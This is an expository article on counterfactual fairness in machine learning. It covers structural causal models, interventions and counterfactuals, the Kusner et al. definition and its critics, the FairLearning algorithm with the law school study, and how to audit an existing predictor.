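# Counterfactual fairness and its causal assumptions, compared with total effect and no proxy discrimination

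## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A prediction about an individual is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different. Lenders, insurers, employers and police forces use predictors, which are rules that turn information on file about a person into a score or decision. Engineers usually train these rules on past records. If those records contain discrimination, the predictor can repeat it, even if the protected attribute is not an input. Counterfactual fairness relies on causal models, which describe how some facts about a person affect others.

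The two founding papers of this causal approach appeared in 2017. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues named and defined the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues independently proposed a causal criterion based on proxies, which are features, such as a name, that can stand in for a protected attribute.

A bank scores loan applicants and lends to anyone who reaches 50. An applicant from a religious minority scores 48, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant suspects that religion had something to do with it, which could mean several things. Do members of the minority score lower than other people? Would scores change if everyone in the population belonged to the minority, or if nobody did? Would this applicant, given their own history, have got the loan as a member of the majority?

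The answers can differ for the same bank. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. Comparing the groups as they are is observation, changing everyone's religion is an intervention, and asking what would have happened to one refused applicant is a counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining. Anyone who can answer every counterfactual question about a system can also answer the questions about interventions and observations, but the reverse almost never holds.

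### Structural causal models

One mathematical object yields the answers at all three levels: the structural causal model. It contains observed variables V, such as an applicant's religion, income and score, and latent variables U, unobserved factors that nothing else in the model causes. Each observed variable has an equation,

V_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i),

which gives its value as a function of some other observed variables (its parents, pa_i) and some latent variables. The last ingredient is P(U), a probability distribution that describes how the latent variables vary across the population.

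The arrow replaces the equals sign to show that the right-hand side of a structural equation determines the left, and not the reverse. Pearl's 2009 survey, *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y, with y = βx + u. A reader could solve this equation for x and wrongly conclude that symptoms influence diseases.

The latent variables are the model's only source of randomness. Once their values are fixed, the equations determine every observed variable. Pearl therefore treats an individual as a setting u of the latent variables. The same equations apply to everyone, so individuals differ only in u. This is a large idealisation, but it gives "this applicant, in other circumstances" a definite meaning.

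A causal graph shows which variables enter each of the model's equations, but not the equations themselves. It has a point for each observed variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's equation, and it contains no cycles. In a lending example from Kusner and colleagues, a person's group affects whether they have a job, and having a job affects whether they default on a loan. Employment also depends on two latent variables, the applicant's qualifications and whether the recruiter is prejudiced. Employment and default are both descendants of the protected attribute, group, because it affects them directly or through other variables. Employment is also a mediator, since it lies on the causal path from group to default. Kusner and colleagues suggest a possible equation for employment, which the graph omits, under which a qualified person gets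 the job unless the recruiter is prejudiced and the person belongs to the disfavoured group.

Omitting an arrow from a causal graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one. A missing arrow means that one variable has exactly zero direct influence on another, while an arrow allows for an influence of any size, including a negligible one. Disputes about whether a causal graph is right should therefore focus mostly on the arrows it lacks.

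A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Suppose that people in one region are more likely to belong to the minority faith and that wages there are low for everybody. Religion and income will then be correlated in the data even if neither affects the other. A recorded confounder appears as a node in the graph, while a latent one is usually shown as a dashed double-headed arrow between the variables it affects.

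A model is Markovian if no latent variable affects more than one observed variable and the latent variables are independent of one another. Bareinboim and colleagues use "semi-Markovian" for the wider class of models that allows latent variables to be shared or correlated, but Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, apply the term only where each latent variable appears in at most two equations.

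### Observation and intervention

Suppose two equations describe the bank's scores:

A ← U₁

Ŷ ← 60 − 5A + U₂

The protected attribute A is 1 for members of the religious minority and 0 for everyone else, and the predictor Ŷ is the score. Belonging to the minority directly or indirectly lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, perhaps because employers pay its members less. U₂ covers everything else that affects the score, such as old debts and wages in the applicant's home region. Most members of the minority live in a poor region, so U₂ averages −9 among them and +3 among everyone else. Because the minority makes up a quarter of the population, the overall average is 0.

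An auditor who looks only at the records finds a mean score of 60 − 5 − 9 = 46 in the minority and 60 + 3 = 63 in the majority, a gap of 17 points. The auditor has compared P(Ŷ | A=1) with P(Ŷ | A=0), the distributions of scores among people who in fact have each value of the attribute. Demographic parity is the requirement that these distributions be equal:

P(Ŷ | A=0) = P(Ŷ | A=1).

The bank fails it. Checking demographic parity takes no causal model, only records of scores and group membership.

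An intervention, which Pearl writes do(A=a), replaces the model's equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equation and the distribution of the latent variables unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues trace this device to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who used it in 1943. Under do(A=1), everybody belongs to the minority, including the people from the prosperous region, so U₂ averages 0 and the mean score is 55. Under do(A=0), the mean score is 60. The means of P(Ŷ | do(A=1)) and P(Ŷ | do(A=0)) therefore differ by 5 points, compared with 17 in the records. The remaining 12 points are a spurious effect, caused by region rather than religion.

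The 5 in the equation keeps its causal meaning however strongly the latent variables U₁ and U₂ are correlated. Pearl stresses that the correlation only makes the coefficient harder to estimate from records. If U₁ and U₂ were independent, U₂ would have the same distribution in both groups, and observing group membership would give the same results as intervening on it. Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to be unconfounded in this way. This is easier to accept for sex than for religion, which varies with place and family, as do many other things that affect income.

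Confounding can also hide an effect. Makhlouf and colleagues invent an automated system that decides which teachers to fire, and treat the starting level of a teacher's class as the attribute that must not count against the teacher. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods and half in poor ones. Classes start out strong in 80% of cases in rich neighbourhoods and in 20% of cases in poor ones. The system fires teachers at these rates:

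| | Class starts weak | Class starts strong |
|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood | 1% | 2% |
| Rich neighbourhood | 25% | 6.75% |

In the records, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of teachers with strong ones. Demographic parity holds perfectly. The 25% rate barely shows because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods have weak classes. An intervention that gives every teacher a weak class removes the link between neighbourhood and class, so each neighbourhood, C, counts according to its share of the whole population:

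P(Ŷ=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_c P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, C=c) P(C=c).

This gives a firing rate of 13% if all classes start weak and about 4.4% if all start strong. The observed rates come from the same table but weight the neighbourhoods by P(C=c | A=a), their shares among teachers who have that kind of class. The observed rates are equal, while the rates under intervention differ threefold, only because the weights are different.

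Because nobody can randomly assign people a religion or a race, do(A=a) rarely describes a feasible experiment. It is an operation on the model's equations, so its result is only as reliable as those equations.

### Counterfactuals

The mean scores of 55 and 60 are both above the bank's cut-off, but they do not show what the applicant who scored 48 would have scored had A been different. The do-notation alone cannot express this question, because it involves both the applicant's actual score and a hypothetical one. Pearl marks the hypothetical score with a subscript, writing Ŷ_{A←0}(u) for the score that a person with latent values u would have received had A been 0. His method for finding it has three steps.

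1. **Abduction.** Use the evidence about the person to work out the latent variables. The applicant has A = 1 and a score of 48, so 48 = 60 − 5 + U₂, and U₂ = −7.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with the counterfactual value, A = 0.
3. **Prediction.** Compute the score from the altered equations with the latent value from abduction: 60 − 0 − 7 = 53.

The applicant would have got the loan as a member of the majority. Another applicant from the same minority who scored 40 would have scored 45 as a member of the majority, but the bank would still have refused the loan. Religion lowers both applicants' scores by 5 points but changes the bank's decision only for the first.

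The arithmetic is easy because the equation is additive, so a single observed score determines U₂ exactly. In most models, the evidence is consistent with many latent values, and abduction produces a probability distribution over them. Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical case of this kind. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, and every other patient who takes it dies. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show.

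In the records the drug looks like a success, since 74% of patients who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if everyone were given the drug, only the 25% of patients who are resistant would survive, whereas 40% would survive if nobody took it. The counterfactual question is what share of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2%, because only resistant patients survive with the drug, and they make up about 2% of those who died untreated. This low share shows that the doctors were choosing well which patients to treat.

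The example shows that interventions and counterfactuals differ in the distribution they use for the latent variables. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains that an intervention uses the distribution in the whole population, while a counterfactual uses the distribution after updating on what actually happened to the person. The rest of the calculation is the same. In a fairness analysis, the counterfactual answer about an applicant therefore depends on which facts about the applicant enter the abduction step.

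Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that such statements mean anything, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without an attribute. Pearl replies that "refused as a member of the minority and accepted as a member of the majority" describes an ordinary event, namely the set of latent values u for which one altered model gives a refusal and the other gives an acceptance. P(U) assigns that set a probability like any other. This answers the charge of meaninglessness, at least for anyone who accepts the model, but it does not make the probability observable, and a critic who doubts the equations has no obvious experiment to test them with. Bareinboim and colleagues say of their own example that dead patients cannot try the other treatment. However, Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, describe some counterfactual quantities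 that can be studied experimentally with a special form of randomisation.

### Identifiability

All the calculations so far assumed that the equations were known. A real auditor has a table of records and perhaps a causal graph on which experts agree. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered. Answering them requires extra assumptions, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe causal inference as requiring assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

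Identifiability concerns whether a given set of assumptions is enough to determine a quantity from data. A quantity is identifiable from a graph and data if every model that has this graph and produces this data distribution gives the quantity the same value. It is therefore not identifiable if even two such models give it different values. A larger sample will not help, because both models fit a sample of any size equally well.

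Bareinboim and colleagues construct such a pair of models for the effect of an intervention. In both models, a hidden coin flip determines A and enters the equation for an outcome Y. Y = 1 for a quarter of the people with A = 1 in each model. In one of them, Y also becomes 1 whenever A differs from the coin flip. That never happens in the records, where A always matches the flip, but under do(A=1) it happens to half the population. The probability that Y = 1 under do(A=1) is therefore 5/8 in that model and 1/4 in the other.

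The hidden common cause makes this possible. In a Markovian model, the graph and the data identify the effect of every intervention, through the formula from the teacher example with the parents of A in place of the neighbourhood. The formula requires every combination of values of A and its parents to occur in the data. If no teacher in a rich neighbourhood had ever had a weak class, we could not have calculated the 25% from the records. In semi-Markovian models, some effects are identifiable and others are not, depending on where the hidden common causes lie in the graph. Counterfactuals are harder to identify than the effects of interventions, and may not be identifiable even in a Markovian model.

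## What counterfactual fairness requires, and why it conditions on all features

Counterfactual fairness turns the three-step calculation for a single applicant into a requirement that a predictor must meet for every applicant. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for any features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

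for every prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute can take.

The condition after the bar is the same on both sides and describes an actual person's record, which consists of their attribute a and their features x, meaning everything else on file about them. On the left, the intervention sets the attribute to the value the person already has. This changes nothing, so the left side is the distribution of actual predictions for people with this record. On the right, the intervention sets the attribute to a′, and the altered equations produce a new prediction. The capital U means that the latent variables are random, so each side averages over all the latent values that fit the record. The equation must hold for every y, so the two distributions must match in full, not only in their means. It must also hold for every record, so the predictor is unfair if the two sides differ for even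 one record.

The evidence does not include the prediction. In the bank example, the applicant's latent value came from the score of 48. A 2016 textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell conditions on the decision as well as the record. Kusner and colleagues accept this for auditing an existing decision process, but it makes little sense for designing a new one, because a predictor that nobody has built yet cannot be evidence about the people it will score.

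### The features are evidence

In the definition, the condition "X = x" is used only in the abduction step, to narrow down the latent variables. Once the attribute A changes, the model recomputes all of A's descendants. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, explain that "other things being equal" covers only the non-descendants of A. The condition is easy to misread as an instruction to keep the features at x. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the counterfactual person as belonging to another group with all other non-protected attributes constant, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) has similar wording.

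*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies software for a programme against the misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week the software decides whether a patient gets an automated call or a call from a live counsellor, partly based on the pain the patient reports. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. If an auditor changes a Hispanic patient's ethnicity on file but leaves the pain score alone, software that never reads the ethnicity field will make the same choice and pass the test. Counterfactual fairness requires the auditor to also work out what pain score the patient would have reported with a different ethnicity. Given that score, the software might well have assigned the counsellor.

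*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) adds that if only the attribute changed, counterfactual fairness would be indistinguishable from individual fairness, an older requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes an audit that follows the correct reading. The auditor generates a counterfactual record for each person, with recomputed features, and counts how many decisions change from refusal to acceptance and how many change the other way.

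*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) uses the name "counterfactual fairness" for a criterion that deliberately holds the direct causes of the outcome, other than the protected attribute, at their observed values. In its recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender can change their given name but not their education, because education directly affects job performance. An employer could then freely use educational differences caused by gender, which the original definition does not allow.

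Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with the structural equation X = A + U and the predictor Ŷ = λU, where λ is nonzero. For a person with A = 1 and X = 5, abduction gives U = 4, so the prediction is 4λ. Had A been 0, X would have been 4, but U and the prediction would have been the same. This holds for every record, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

Now suppose an auditor instead intervenes on A and compares people who end up with the same feature value x. If the intervention sets A to a, these people have U = x − a, and if it sets A to a′, they have U = x − a′. Their mean predictions differ:

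E[Ŷ | do(A=a), X=x] − E[Ŷ | do(A=a′), X=x] = λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a).

Kusner and colleagues print this result with the sign reversed, as λ(a − a′), but it matters here only that the result is not zero. The auditor has compared two different people who both have X = 5, one with U = 4 and the other with U = 5. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, calls such a contrast "non-sensical" in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), because the same person will not in general have X = x under both values of the attribute.

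The same comparison can also make an unfair predictor look fair. If Ŷ = X, everyone with X = 5 gets a prediction of 5, whatever their attribute, so the auditor finds no difference. But the person with A = 1 and X = 5 would have got a prediction of 4 if A had been 0.

### The red car

Many organisations try to avoid discrimination by deleting the protected attribute from a predictor's inputs, which is called fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues show that this can introduce unfairness. In their example, a car insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can observe a car's colour but not its driver's aggressiveness. If it charges more for red cars, members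 of the group will pay more on average because of a preference unrelated to their risk.

A linear version makes the size of the problem exact. Let X measure how red the car is, U how aggressive the driver is, and Y the accident rate:

X = αA + βU,  Y = γU,

with A and U independent and no coefficient equal to zero. An insurer that leaves out race and fits Y to X by least squares gets the predictor Ŷ = λX, where

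λ = βγ Var(U) / (α² Var(A) + β² Var(U)).

Suppose α, β and γ are all 1, half of all drivers belong to the group (so Var(A) = 1/4), and Var(U) = 3/4. Then λ = 0.75. Each member of the group gets a prediction 0.75 higher than the same driver would have got outside it, even though their accident rate would have been the same.

If the insurer includes race, least squares gives X a coefficient of γ/β and A a coefficient of −αγ/β. The predictor becomes

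Ŷ = (γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU,

which does not change with A. With the numbers above, it is Ŷ = X − A. The race term subtracts exactly the part of the car's redness that is due to race and leaves the part that is due to temperament. An insurer that deletes race from the inputs loses this correction. In this model, every predictor that uses only X is unfair unless it gives everyone the same prediction, because changing A always changes X.

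Adding the attribute works here only because race has no effect on accidents. In Kusner and colleagues' second example, a city predicts crime from arrest records to decide where to send police. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are arrested more often, whatever they do. The linear model therefore gains a term for neighbourhood and becomes Y = γU + θX. A regression on both X and A now reproduces Y exactly, including the term θαA, so its prediction changes with race because race affects the arrest records themselves.

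### Predictors that use only non-descendants

Kusner and colleagues prove that one class of predictors is always safe: a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A. (A does not count as a non-descendant of itself.)

To see why, let W be a non-descendant of A. An intervention on A alters only A's own equation. W's equation contains W's parents, their equations contain their own parents, and so on back to the latent variables. A appears nowhere in this chain, since otherwise a path of arrows would lead from A to W and W would be a descendant. The intervention therefore cannot change W, and

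W_{A←a}(u) = W_{A←a′}(u) for every u.

Any function of such variables also has the same value under both interventions, for every u. Averaging over the latent values consistent with a given record then gives the same distribution on both sides of the definition.

Nothing in the model causes the latent variables, so a predictor can use them without violating counterfactual fairness. Race and sex affect so much of a person's life that a typical record may contain few or no features unaffected by them. Developers therefore usually have to infer latent variables from the record.

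The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The insurer's predictor X − A uses both the attribute and one of its descendants, but it is fair because their effects cancel. Kusner and colleagues do not expect this to happen in general. The lemma also does not guarantee a useful predictor. Silva remarks that anyone who wants a counterfactually fair predictor can flip a coin. The definition limits the information a prediction may use, and developers then look for the most accurate predictor within that limit.

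### Why condition on everything, and how individual is the result?

Counterfactual fairness conditions on all features, including those that are products of discrimination, because they carry information about the person. Even if religious discrimination has lowered an applicant's income, that income is still evidence of the applicant's skill and effort. An auditor who ignored it would know less about the applicant and would have to rely on what is typical of the group. Silva recalls that the authors wanted the definition to make this explicit. They were arguing against fairness through unawareness, which discards A, and against a proposal by Nabi and Shpitser that, in Silva's account, ruled out conditioning on mediators.

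The other reason is that a complaint of discrimination usually concerns one person. A refused applicant gains little from learning that religion makes no difference on average, since harm to some people can offset advantages to others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call a measure more powerful when it conditions on finer detail. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that finding no effect at one level of detail permits no conclusion about finer levels. *The Fairness Field Guide* lets the auditor choose which recorded variables to condition on, so its version can cover either one applicant's full profile or a broad group. However, finer conditioning makes it less likely that the data can identify the answer.

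Conditioning on all features is as fine as the record allows, but two people with identical records can still have different latent values. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore question whether the criterion is really individual. They distinguish a unit-level version,

Ŷ_{A←a}(u) = Ŷ_{A←a′}(u) for every u,

from the feature-conditional version, which for a yes-or-no decision amounts to

Σ_u [Ŷ_{A←a}(u) − Ŷ_{A←a′}(u)] P(u | x, a) = 0.

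The unit-level version requires every difference to be zero, while the feature-conditional version requires only that the differences average to zero among people with the same record.

Suppose a loan officer relies partly on an unrecorded impression from an interview. Among applicants from a religious minority who share a certain record, half get the loan because of the impression they make, but would have been refused if they had belonged to the majority religion. The other half are refused, but would have got the loan if they had belonged to the majority. The approval rate for this record is 50% with either religion, so the feature-conditional version is satisfied, even though changing any one of these applicants' religion would reverse the decision.

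Part of the dispute is about notation. Plečko and Bareinboim read the original definition as fixing u while also conditioning on the record. They prove that this reading is equivalent to the unit-level version, because nothing random remains once u is fixed. Silva answers that the definition uses a capital U, which denotes a random variable, so it was always meant to be the feature-conditional version. Silva still calls this version individual, because its equation compares the same person under two values of the attribute.

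The two versions are nearly equivalent for ordinary software that computes its prediction from A and X without randomness. Everyone with the same record gets the same prediction, say 48. The left side of the definition therefore puts all its probability on 48, and the right side must too. This means that changing the attribute must leave the prediction at 48 for every latent value that fits the record, except perhaps for a set of values with zero probability.

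A gap can remain if the predictor adds random noise. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition that requires the two predictions to be equal with probability one. A predictor that drew fresh noise for each value of the attribute would fail it, but they doubted that such noise is unfair. Silva calls these cases "essentially useless scenarios". That seems right for software, but not for the loan officer, whose decisions depend on something that is not in the record. Plečko and Bareinboim's distinction therefore matters most in audits of human decisions, though Silva says such audits were never the main purpose of counterfactual fairness.

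*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proposes a newer variant. It recovers one latent quantity from a person's record, changes the attribute, and then draws new features at random from people who share that quantity and have the new attribute. For example, a pupil who couldn't finish homework because of a noisy neighbour may have a quiet neighbour in the counterfactual. Under the paper's assumptions, the criterion then reduces to demographic parity among people with the same latent quantity, which is easier to enforce with existing statistical methods but compares groups rather than individuals.

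Even the unit-level version measures only the combined effect of all causal paths. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company in which women perform one unit better than men and an executive's unconscious bias adds one unit to men's salaries. The two effects cancel, so each woman earns exactly what she would have earned as a man. This satisfies both versions of the criterion, although the executive discriminates directly. Silva objects that the example concerns an existing salary and not a predictor, and points out that anyone who thinks performance should count can use a path-specific variant, which allows the attribute to affect the prediction along some causal paths but not others. Somebody then has to decide which paths are acceptable, because the definition does not specify them.

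### Causes of the protected attribute

In a causal graph without cycles, a cause of the protected attribute cannot also be its descendant, so by the lemma a predictor may use that cause. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race. If only the applicant's own race is protected, a lender could score applicants by their mothers' race and still be counterfactually fair.

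Kusner and colleagues attribute this result to the choice of protected attributes, not to the definition. They argue that if race is protected, the mother's race should be too. More generally, they expect the set of protected attributes to include the causes of its members, a property called ancestral closure.

Several critics took it to be a condition of the method, and Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, describe it as an explicit requirement. Plečko and Bareinboim object that it is very demanding, because every cause of the attribute would have to be measured, and that it rules out spurious effects. Such effects look common in real data. In COMPAS, a widely used dataset on criminal defendants, race is correlated with age and sex, and the data do not record what might explain this. Religion and sex can also vary with location,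 as when China's one-child policy shifted the sex ratio mainly in cities.

Silva replies that ancestral closure "was never a fundamental property" of counterfactual fairness. The authors added the passage after a discussion with reviewers, and Silva accepts the blame for its confusing wording. People make a value judgement about which attributes deserve protection before they apply the definition, and they may revise it after seeing the causal graph. The lemma supports Silva because it explicitly permits predictors that closure would forbid.

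The reply does not remove the worry about spurious effects. Suppose the bank eliminates the 5-point reduction that religion causes in minority members' scores and changes nothing else. Its scores are now counterfactually fair with respect to religion, but the minority still scores 12 points lower on average because of region. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to treat region as a protected attribute too or add another criterion.

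Fawkes and colleagues also object to combining ancestral closure with independent latent variables. Together, these assumptions imply that if the men in a dataset had been women, they would on average have looked just like the women in it. For data on law school applicants, this means that every man who applied would also have gone to college, taken the entrance test and applied if he had been born female. Fawkes and colleagues find this implausible, since social pressure may have kept some women from applying.

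They give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. An applicant who reaches law school despite it is probably exceptional, but the model would treat the applicant as average. Silva answers with a predictor that combines each applicant's actual test score with their counterfactual one. Suppose the disability lowers a person's score by 10 points. A disabled applicant who scored 70 would have scored 80 without it, while a non-disabled applicant who scored 70 would have scored 60 with it. If the predictor averages the two scores, the disabled applicant gets 75 and the non-disabled applicant gets 65.

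The definition can identify the exceptional applicant only if the causal model gets the counterfactual score right. Silva's calculation works if the model contains the true 10-point loss. But if only exceptional disabled students apply, disabled and non-disabled applicants may have similar test scores, and a model fitted to those applicants could find no loss. Both applicants would then get 70.

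## Building a counterfactually fair predictor with latent variables

Building a counterfactually fair predictor requires information about people that is unaffected by their protected attribute, and the records may contain very little of it. Kusner and colleagues propose inferring it with an algorithm called FairLearning, which uses a causal model to estimate each person's latent variables from their record, then trains a predictor on the estimates.

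### The FairLearning algorithm

The developer supplies a dataset of past cases, with the protected attribute a_i, features x_i and true outcome y_i of each person i, and a causal model M that includes the latent variables. The predictor has the form Ŷ = g_θ(U, X_nd). Here X_nd stands for the features that are not descendants of the protected attribute, and θ for the numbers that training adjusts. The function g can be anything from a simple regression to a neural network. The algorithm has four steps:

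1. For each person, draw m possible values of the latent variables from P_M(U | x_i, a_i), the model's distribution of U given that person's record.
2. Replace the person's row in the dataset with m copies, one for each draw. Every copy keeps the person's true outcome.
3. Choose the θ that gives the smallest total error over the enlarged dataset, using only the draws and the non-descendants as inputs.
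4. For a new person with record (x*, a*), report the average prediction over the latent values that fit the record, E[g_θ(U, x*_nd) | x*, a*].

With ℓ as the measure of error, such as the squared difference, training approximately minimises

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(y_i, g_θ(U_i, x_i,nd)) | x_i, a_i].

Step 1 is abduction for each person in the dataset. Few models have a simple formula for P_M(U | x, a), so Kusner and colleagues suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that samples values of U roughly in proportion to their probability. The protected attribute and its descendants affect the prediction only through this inference about U. The true outcome can help fit the causal model beforehand, but it cannot be used to infer U in step 1, because a new applicant has no outcome yet.

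Suppose half of the bank's applicants in each religious group are reliable and half are not, and the record shows only religion and whether the applicant has a steady job. In the majority, 90% of reliable people and 30% of unreliable people have one. Employers discriminate, so in the minority the figures are 60% and 10%. By Bayes' rule, an applicant with a steady job is reliable with probability 75% in the majority and 86% in the minority, where jobs are harder to get. With seven draws, the minority applicant's row would typically become six rows marked "reliable" and one marked "unreliable". Suppose that training then produces a predictor that gives reliable people a score of 80 and unreliable people 40. Step 4 reports these averages:

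| | Steady job | No steady job |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70 | 45 |
| Minority | 74 | 52 |

The same evidence counts for more when it comes from someone who faced discrimination. However, the lemma about non-descendants covers only the scores of 80 and 40, which depend only on reliability, and not the averages, which depend on the record. A minority applicant with a score of 74 would have scored either 70 or 45 as a member of the majority. The output of step 4, taken as a rule that turns records into scores, is therefore not exactly counterfactually fair in this example, even though both groups average 60.

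The gap disappears if the record determines the latent variables exactly, because step 4 then has nothing to average over. According to Kusner and colleagues, a predictor built on latent variables also satisfies demographic parity, given the model's assumptions, if the record determines those variables, but it need not if they are uncertain.

### Three levels of assumption

A counterfactually fair predictor can sometimes be built without a full causal model. For example, a predictor that gives everyone the same score is fair under every model, but it is useless for prediction. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions, and developers adopt stronger assumptions to regain accuracy.

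A Level 1 predictor uses only recorded features that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The developer needs a partial causal order, meaning enough causal knowledge to say that the attribute does not affect these features, but does not need to write equations or propose latent variables. For example, the bank could use age, assuming that religion does not affect age.

Level 2 adds latent variables as causes of the recorded features, and its equations give probabilities instead of exact values. The steady-job example is a Level 2 model. The developer has to decide which latent variables exist, which features they affect and what kind of distribution links them, and can then estimate the parameters of those distributions from data.

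Level 3 specifies everything, so that the observed causes and the latent variables together fix each feature exactly. The usual choice is an additive error model,

V_i = f_i(pa_i) + e_i,

in which pa_i are the observed causes of V_i and the error e_i covers all its other causes. Once the developer has fitted f_i, subtraction gives e_i, and no sampling is necessary. The errors become the predictor's inputs. This extracts the most information from the record, but it assumes that changing the protected attribute from one value to another moves a feature by the same amount for everybody whose other observed causes are the same.

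The stronger assumptions let a developer use information from descendants of the protected attribute. An exam score, for example, may reflect both discrimination and ability. To use only the ability, the developer has to specify how the two combine, which is the purpose of the structural equations. The equations are unnecessary if the predictor leaves out every descendant.

### The law school study

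Kusner and colleagues tested these methods on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. The survey records each student's race, sex, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, law school entrance exam score (LSAT) and first-year average grade (FYA). The task is to predict FYA without unfairness by race or sex. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect all three measures of performance, so they have no features to use in a Level 1 predictor.

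Their Level 2 model has one latent variable, the student's knowledge K, which is independent of race R and sex S:

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + k_G K + r_G R + s_G S, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + k_L K + r_L R + s_L S))

FYA ~ Normal(k_F K + r_F R + s_F S, 1)

The Poisson distribution is a standard choice for whole numbers, such as exam scores. The lower-case letters are weights estimated from the data. Kusner and colleagues estimated K with Stan, a programming language for statistical models, and predicted the first-year grade from K alone.

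The Level 3 model drops K and gives each measure its own error term:

GPA = b_G + r_G R + s_G S + ε_G

LSAT = b_L + r_L R + s_L S + ε_L

FYA = b_F + r_F R + s_F S + ε_F

The errors may be correlated with one another but not with race or sex. To estimate them, Kusner and colleagues predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex and subtracted the predictions from the actual values. The fair predictor therefore uses only how far each student's results lie above or below the model's prediction for someone of that race and sex.

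They trained on 80% of the students and measured the root mean squared error on the rest:

| Inputs to the predictor | Test error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT, with race and sex omitted | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge K (Level 2) | 0.929 |
| Additive errors ε_G and ε_L (Level 3) | 0.918 |

The Level 3 predictor is more accurate than the Level 2 one, as its extra assumptions should allow, because it keeps two numbers about each student where K keeps one. Both have errors only 5% to 6% above that of the unrestricted predictor, but first-year grades are hard to predict from these data even without a fairness restriction. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, repeated the comparison on 20,412 of the students and added a predictor that gives everyone the same grade. Its error was 0.952, against 0.896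 with all features and 0.932 with latent knowledge. The latent-knowledge predictor therefore kept only about a third of the improvement that using all features gave over a constant guess.

Kusner and colleagues also tested whether the two ordinary predictors are counterfactually fair. Nobody knows how these students would have done if they had been of another race, so the test assumes the Level 2 model is true. They fitted the model, generated data from it using the students' actual race and sex and then using counterfactual values, and plotted the predicted grades for both. For a fair predictor, the two curves should coincide. When the predictor used all features, the curves differed for every change of race but not for a change of sex. Omitting race and sex from the inputs brought the curves closer, but they still didn't coincide. Changing sex made little difference because it has little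 influence in the fitted model, with weights for men and women of 0.93 and 1.06 in the GPA equation and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation.

They anticipate the complaint that a method will naturally look good if the test assumes its own model. They reply that researchers routinely assess causal methods this way, since the aim is to see how a method copes with a limited sample when its assumptions hold, and that checking the causal model is a separate job. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but a law school also needs to know whether the causal model is right. The curves show that the ordinary predictors treat race unfairly if the model is right, but they could not have exposed a mistake in it, and no data can test some of its assumptions.

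Calling the latent variable K "knowledge" is not evidence that it measures knowledge. In the equations, K is whatever raises all three results together and is independent of race and sex. Spare time or paid tutoring could be part of it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in another example, which uses 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. In their model, race and a latent variable called "criminality" both affect whether officers found a weapon on the man and whether they frisked, searched or arrested him or used force. They say they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model.

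### Auditing an existing predictor

FairLearning builds a new predictor, but an auditor usually faces one that is already in use. Makhlouf and colleagues adapt the procedure to this case:

1. Fit the causal model to the data and estimate the distribution of each person's latent variables.
2. For each person, create one counterfactual record for every other value of the protected attribute, and recompute the remaining variables by abduction, action and prediction.
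3. Run the existing predictor on the counterfactual records and compare its predictions with those for the original ones.

The auditor needs to be able to run the predictor on new inputs, because past decisions don't cover invented records, but does not need to know how the predictor works internally.

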